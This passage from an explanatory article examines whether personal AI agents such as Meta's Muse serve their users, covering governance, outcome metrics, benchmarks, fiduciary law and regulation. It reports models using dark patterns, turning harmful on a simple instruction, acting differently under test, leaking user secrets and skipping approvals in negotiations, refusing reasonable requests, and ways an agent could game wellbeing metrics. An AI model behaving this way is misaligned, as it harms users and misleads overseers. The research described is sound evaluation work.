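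A loyal agent is only a partial defence. A bookkeeper's agent may be a superb negotiator, but if software does her job for less than she pays in rent, the agent has little to bargain with. Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it for valuable inventions will make more sense than using it to replace workers. He also expects many more people to start businesses. He may be right, but Frazier notes that investors are putting huge sums into agents for various professions, in pursuit of $1.4 trillion a year in work that AI might automate. If computing power were auctioned, employers hoping to save on salaries could also outbid the people whose jobs were at risk.

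Kulveit and colleagues include personal agents among their possible remedies, in the form of AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Brandtzaeg is more doubtful that helping individuals is enough, because problems such as climate change and pandemics require people to decide and act together. Agents could help neighbours organise, but someone would still have to accept a compromise that isn't ideal for them.

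### Which checks exist today?

Labs already compete, which addresses some of these objections because models from different companies are less likely to share every fault. Frazier, who is sympathetic to Zuckerberg's aims, wants many developers with different approaches and advises supporters of open AI not to rely on Meta alone. Competition would work better if users could take their agent's memory with them when they switched companies. It doesn't help much when all the companies want the same thing, such as weaker regulation.

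Users can also choose open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy that no company can alter or switch off. Meta has been inconsistent about releasing its models this way. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, as Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year, which can run on a personal computer. It also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

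Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) agrees with Zuckerberg that people need open models they can examine and control. But he says if everyone ran Meta's models, even fully open ones, "we will have lost". He suspects Meta will do what Google did with Android, using free software to win the market and then adding parts it controls. Open weights also create a risk that closed models don't, because a developer can't recall the weights if someone finds a dangerous use for them.

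Meta has promised user-held encryption keys for Muse but has not yet delivered them. The keys would stop Meta from reading a user's files, but not from deciding how the model behaves.

Zuckerberg also proposes giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. He writes that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker. In August he said Meta was putting this structure in place, but by early December there were no public reports of the board holding back a model under it.

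The directors' independence also has limits. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, shows that Zuckerberg's family holding companies had about 56.1 per cent of the votes on 20 October. Daly points out that this lets him control who sits on the board that is supposed to check him. Also on 20 October, the holding companies approved a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta can use to raise money or pay staff without weakening his control. A committee of independent directors had recommended the change, but the other shareholders could not block it.

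A director could still embarrass Meta by resigning over an unsafe release, so the plan is better than nothing. But Frazier recalls two earlier attempts to share authority. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies, then dropped the system after a few years. It later created the Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post, and he considers the results disappointing.

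Outside auditors could give the directors information that doesn't come from Meta's staff. On 29 September Zuckerberg and other technology executives met President Trump and agreed to combine internal risk assessments with external audits. Company leaders would have to review the auditors' reports, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the commitments are voluntary but that the White House is considering whether to make them binding.

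## What could keep a personal agent on its user's side?

Several measures would help keep a personal agent on its user's side, especially in combination, but none would be enough alone. Companies could judge an agent by whether its users reach their own goals instead of by how much they use it. Lawmakers could impose a duty of loyalty on providers, and users could get the means to inspect an agent or leave it. As of December 2026, most of these measures exist only as promises, prototypes and proposals. Chatbot laws mainly protect children and people who use companion apps. Europe's ban on manipulative AI also covers other adults, but only when significant harm is likely.

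### Asking users later

A thumbs-up records what users think of advice before they act on it, while a survey a month later can record what they think afterward, for example once a hotel stay is over and the bill has arrived. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o episode by promising to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Delay helps only with mistakes that users eventually discover, and they may never learn that the agent left out a better hotel. Surveys can also miss unhappy users. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 400 are not, and 30 per cent of the first group reply but only 10 per cent of the second. The company gets 180 good reports and 40 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 82 per cent instead of 60. The company could correct much of this bias by paying a small random sample of users enough that nearly all of them reply.

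The question a company asks its users also matters, because "Are you satisfied?" invites people to rate the agent's manner. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the choice of proxies for wellbeing as a central difficulty in designing assistants, and leaves open whether assistants should improve users' lives or merely avoid harming them. If the user sets a goal in advance, the company avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to decide what a good life is.

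### Eight weeks of sleep

Zuckerberg's agent monitors his sleep, according to Meta's August essay. Suppose a woman who sleeps six hours a night tells her agent she wants to sleep seven. The agent can move her early meetings, order groceries before the evening and save its suggestions for the morning. After eight weeks, the company checks her watch's sleep record and asks whether she would want the same help again, but ignores how many messages she sent.

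The company could compare two versions of the agent by randomly assigning users with the same goal to version A, version B, or a group that waits eight weeks for help. In this invented example, version A starts a bedtime conversation about the user's day, while version B mostly works in the background.

| | Version A | Version B | Waiting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per user per week | 45 | 8 | 0 |
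| Change in sleep per night | +18 minutes | +32 minutes | +12 minutes |
| Would want the same help again | 58% | 71% | – |

Version A does much better on messages, but version B does more for the users' goal. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because people tend to set such goals after unusually bad weeks. Subtracting the waiting group's 12-minute improvement leaves a gain of 6 minutes for version A and 20 for version B. If changes in sleep have a standard deviation of an hour, about 290 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference between the two versions.

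Measuring sleep with a watch and asking users later whether they want the same help again catch different faults. A user who gained 40 minutes of sleep by giving up evenings with friends may not want that help again, even though the watch recorded an improvement. The watch can also show that bedtime chats added no sleep when the user enjoyed them and may want more.

If a company rewarded its staff for these results, its numbers could still improve without users sleeping better. Its agent could talk users into easier goals, such as ten extra minutes of sleep. Many watches count lying still as sleep, so the agent could raise the recorded total by sending people to bed at nine, even if they lay awake. It could also ask users for their verdict on the morning after a good night.

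The average gain could also rise if users who weren't benefiting dropped their goals and the company stopped counting them. If half of 100 users gain 30 minutes and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 15 minutes. If 25 of those who gained nothing drop out of the count, the average rises to 20. Nobody has to plan any of this, because repeated A/B tests would favour whichever version happened to raise the average this way.

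Some of these tricks are easy to block. The company can decide on the goal and how to measure it at the start, count every user who began, and have an outside firm ask users for their verdict. It can check a few users' measurements with a better device, and ask about something the goal didn't mention, such as time with friends. It would also be safer to use the result to stop bad releases than to tune the agent to improve it, since staff and software are less likely to game a measure they only need to pass.

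### Testing a model before release

An eight-week trial is slow, so developers also use tests that take hours. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, which are design tricks that lead people to do things they didn't intend. Its 660 prompts are designed to draw out six kinds of bad behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it.

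Across 14 models, 48 per cent of answers showed the behaviour in question. Averages ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Llama tried to create a sense of friendship in 97 per cent of the conversations that tested for it. Newer models have since replaced all 14, but the similar scores of models from the same company still suggest that the developer's choices matter.

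HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, also tests how models respond when told to behave badly. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67 per cent began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. Rumage's *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (2025) likewise describes most chatbots as safe by default but easy to steer. A provider writes its agent's standing instructions, so a good score without them is weak evidence of how the finished product will behave.

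The broadest such test so far is ImpactBench, which includes parts of HumaneBench and 25 other benchmarks. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play users in conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models, and had another model judge the transcripts. The ten models showed the helpful behaviour being tested 68.7 per cent of the time, but avoided the harmful behaviour being tested only 53.1 per cent of the time. They differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour than in showing helpful behaviour, with avoidance rates from 29.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. They avoided inviting the user to keep talking or come back just 1.7 per cent of the time.

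The simulated user in these stress tests kept pushing for a failure, so the rates don't show how often people encounter such behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that they measured models' behaviour rather than its effects on users, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second to the related model Terra, though that doesn't prove bias. Where several human experts reviewed the same conversation, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't test any Meta model, so Muse's users can learn little from the ranking.

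Some of the standards are also debatable. In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a dull but stable job against a better one in an expensive city. Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user got frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer." The researchers count this as a failure because the model made the choice for the user. But an adult who has asked several times for a straight answer may want one, and a personal agent exists partly to make decisions for people. A company that trained its agent to pass every such test might produce one that keeps handing questions back to people who wanted help.

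### A duty of loyalty

The law requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, to act with care and in the interest of the people whose affairs they manage. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending such duties to online companies that hold sensitive information about their users. These companies would then be barred from using that information against their users, even if their terms of service made no such promise.

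Balkin, a law professor at Yale, thought an online company's duties should depend on its service and on how much trust and dependence that service creates, not on the company's size, so Facebook's duties would not be exactly the same as a doctor's. He also raised the option of letting companies volunteer for fiduciary status in return for benefits such as tax incentives or legal immunities. Fiduciary duties appealed to him partly because American courts let the law stop a lawyer from revealing a client's secrets despite the right to free speech. He argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the same reasoning could protect people online.

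Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen rejected the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) because they feared it would breed complacency about the power of large platforms. Introducing the essay in an online *Symposium*, they explained that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little economic reason to put users first. They also argued that a doctor needs a patient's secrets to treat the patient, whereas Facebook collects personal data as a condition of access to a network.

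Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, argues that directors' duties to shareholders need not prevent a company from owing loyalty to its users. Most large American companies follow Delaware corporate law, which requires directors to seek profit within the law. If a statute required a company to be loyal to its users, directors who deliberately ignored that duty could be personally liable, even if ignoring it raised profits. Financial firms already owe duties to clients despite strong incentives to exploit them, and Tuch argues that these incentives are the reason for such duties.

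Tuch seems right about the law, but Khan and Pozen's economic point still holds. A company that loses money by being loyal will read its duty as narrowly as it can and lobby to weaken it. Tuch himself says that supporters need to specify what the duties would require.

Balkin's case is stronger for personal agents than for social networks. Muse needs to read someone's messages to do its job, and it uses judgment on that person's behalf, as a lawyer or a broker does. The conflict of interest is also easier to define. A court could apply a rule like "don't let a hotel's fee affect which hotel you book," whereas "don't use data against users" is vague.

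### Promising loyalty by contract

A provider could accept such duties without a new law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the assistant. More expensive plans generally gave users more access and capacity but no stronger legal position.

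Greenwood's report, commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, contrasts this with the terms law firms get from software suppliers. These suppliers often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm's communications with clients could otherwise lose their legal protection. An agent company could offer consumers similar terms. The contract would limit the company's duties to certain tasks, and a separate file would list the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences.

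Greenwood gave a small, older model, GPT-4o mini, such a contract and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. A judging model rated its behaviour acceptable in 33. GPT-4o mini's failures were often refusals of reasonable requests that it wrongly treated as unauthorised. It passed the only two scenarios that tested for conflicts of interest.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a collaboration with the nonprofit Consumer Reports that plans a neutral rating service for agents. People from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a related discussion in which participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must actively advance its user's interests or only avoid harm, and considered who could credibly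 certify such an agent. Consumer Reports chose the stronger requirement for its standard for AI products in consumer finance, which makes the customer's financial interests the primary objective. Consumer Reports can publish ratings and embarrass companies, but it can't make them comply.

### Can today's agents keep their user's secrets?

A contract does little good if the software can't follow its terms. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for a user, in cases such as a refund or the sale of a bicycle. Each model was told the user's private limit, some sensitive facts, and which offers needed approval. Scripted software played the other side and exploited whatever the model revealed. If the model wrote that $425 was the lowest price its user would take, the software offered exactly $425 and did not raise its offer.

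Liu first showed that the task was possible, using a simple program that followed fixed rules. It reached the right outcome without breaking a main duty in 92 per cent of cases, and captured 70 per cent of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, the gain fell to zero. The language models succeeded in between 6 and 75 per cent of cases. Of the agreements they reached, 48 per cent broke at least one duty, such as keeping a secret or getting permission, and a user who saw only that the agent had made a deal wouldn't know this.

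Liu made the test hard in some ways by turning off or limiting the models' reasoning, leaving out the leading commercial models, and making the other side more ruthless than today's AI negotiators tend to be. But extra instructions and a software guard made little difference to the one model Liu tried them on, so better behaviour may have to come from training.

Agents can also overcorrect by refusing legitimate requests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) scores these refusals as well as leaked secrets, because an agent that never did anything would never leak. A third benchmark, from *Loyal Agents* (2026), has 10,298 samples and extends beyond bargaining to shopping and financial advice. An agent could pass all of Liu's negotiations, which test pressure from the other side of a deal, and still favour shops that pay its provider.

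### Changing who runs the agent

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) doubt that a company in Meta's position can offer a loyal agent. They call an agent that serves the business of the company running it a "platform agent", and expect most early successes to be platform agents because the big platforms already have the users, data and money. They want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which would work only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

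Running the agent at home gives the user more control, but it doesn't remove habits the model learned in training. In the DarkBench tests, GPT-4 favoured its developer or its developer's products on 64 per cent of the prompts designed to reveal such bias, and a local copy of a similar model would presumably do the same. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues thought devices wouldn't be able to run good enough agents for some time, and they wanted governments to help pay for open models and computing power.

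Their plan depends on other companies giving these agents access, so they suggest that regulators stop large platforms from blocking them. Such a rule would also help Muse, which Amazon has blocked from its store, but it could require Meta to allow rival agents on Facebook and Instagram. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a firm that starts out selling agent advocates may later find it more profitable to run a platform.

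Smaller changes to a platform agent could also help. Subscriptions reduce the company's need for income from sellers, but free users would get no benefit, and the company would still save money by doing less work for subscribers. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, but a commission could still influence what Muse recommends.

To prevent that, Meta could hide fees from the software that ranks hotels. In the earlier example, this would reduce the weight on the fee to zero, and the agent would book hotel A. Meta would also have to stop using revenue to choose between versions of the agent, since A/B tests could otherwise bring the bias back.

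### Making it easier to leave and to look inside

An agent's memory is largely what keeps a user from switching. Stanford and Consumer Reports are working on a Human Context Protocol, which would connect assistants to separate services that store a person's memories, so a user could change assistants without starting again. If portable memory cut the cost of switching in the earlier example from $60 to $6, the user would recover it in two months instead of 20.

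A user who moves one agent's notes to another still has to reconnect accounts and set permissions, and the new agent may interpret the notes differently. A complete record of someone's life in a standard format is attractive to thieves, and it contains facts about friends who never agreed to the transfer.

Independent audits can detect bias that users can't see. An auditor could send an agent 1,000 requests in which two hotels are equally good and only one pays a fee. An unbiased agent should choose the paying hotel about 500 times, give or take 30, so 560 would be hard to explain by chance. With access to Meta's systems, the auditor could run a better test by switching fees off for a random half of real requests and checking whether the recommendations changed.

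Using real requests in audits matters because companies and models can behave better during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Kapoor and colleagues point to the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for independent audits. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator or a court should choose the auditor or at least be able to reject it. Meta's settlement with the American states already requires an auditor, but only for teenagers' protections on Facebook and Instagram.

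### What the law covers in December 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make an informed decision. The ban protects adults and applies to general agents as well as companion apps. But the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and a hotel choice that leaves the user $6 worse off probably doesn't qualify. The Act's preamble mentions harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could try to add up years of small losses. The Act doesn't protect users in the United States, where Meta first launched Muse.

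The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design in consumer products. It could fill the gap for practices that cause less than significant harm, but it is not yet law.

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, except those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Muse might be covered because it remembers its users and offers to help with their relationships. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, so it is less likely to apply to an agent that mainly runs errands. Both laws require providers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people, in certain circumstances, that they aren't talking to a human, but neither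 would stop an agent from booking hotel B.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025. It asked OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and others how they protect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). An inquiry can lead to rules or lawsuits but doesn't create duties by itself. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices in any consumer product. It could therefore pursue a company that broke a clear promise about Muse, but it would have less to enforce if the company had promised little.

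| Measure | Status | Does it reach a general personal agent for adults? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned | Not yet |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Possibly, if the agent can meet social needs |
| New York's AI companion law | In force | Probably not, if it mainly runs errands |
| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | Opened in 2025 | No, it concerns children and teenagers |

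Other states may go further. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that legislators try again to pass a chatbot law and regulate design features instead of what chatbots write. It also recommends independent oversight and a review of whether the law worked.

### The case against regulating

Opponents of new rules can point out that nobody has yet shown that personal agents harm their users. Muse is three months old. A legislature that acted now would have to guess which features matter, and its guesses could remain in law long after the products had changed. If it required reminders that an agent isn't human, for example, people might come to dismiss them without reading.

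Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. A small firm building an agent advocate may not be able to afford lawyers and auditors for every market, as Meta can. If it gives up, users lose an alternative to Muse. Zuckerberg makes a related argument in Meta's essay, warning that restricting what people can do with AI leads towards centralisation.

Another risk of rules about wellbeing is that officials would have to decide what is good for people, which even experts struggle to agree on. When several experts reviewed the same ImpactBench conversations, pairs of them gave the same verdict 44 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the measure. If a law required a minimum score, every developer would optimise for one group's contested judgments.

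These are good reasons not to write a wellbeing score into law, but weaker reasons to reject a duty to disclose commissions, a right to take one's data elsewhere or access for independent auditors. These measures don't restrict what users can ask an agent to do or require anyone to define a good life. Their costs could fall mainly on the largest providers if the heaviest duties applied only to those above a certain number of users, as in the Digital Services Act. The measures would also produce some of the evidence that opponents say is missing.
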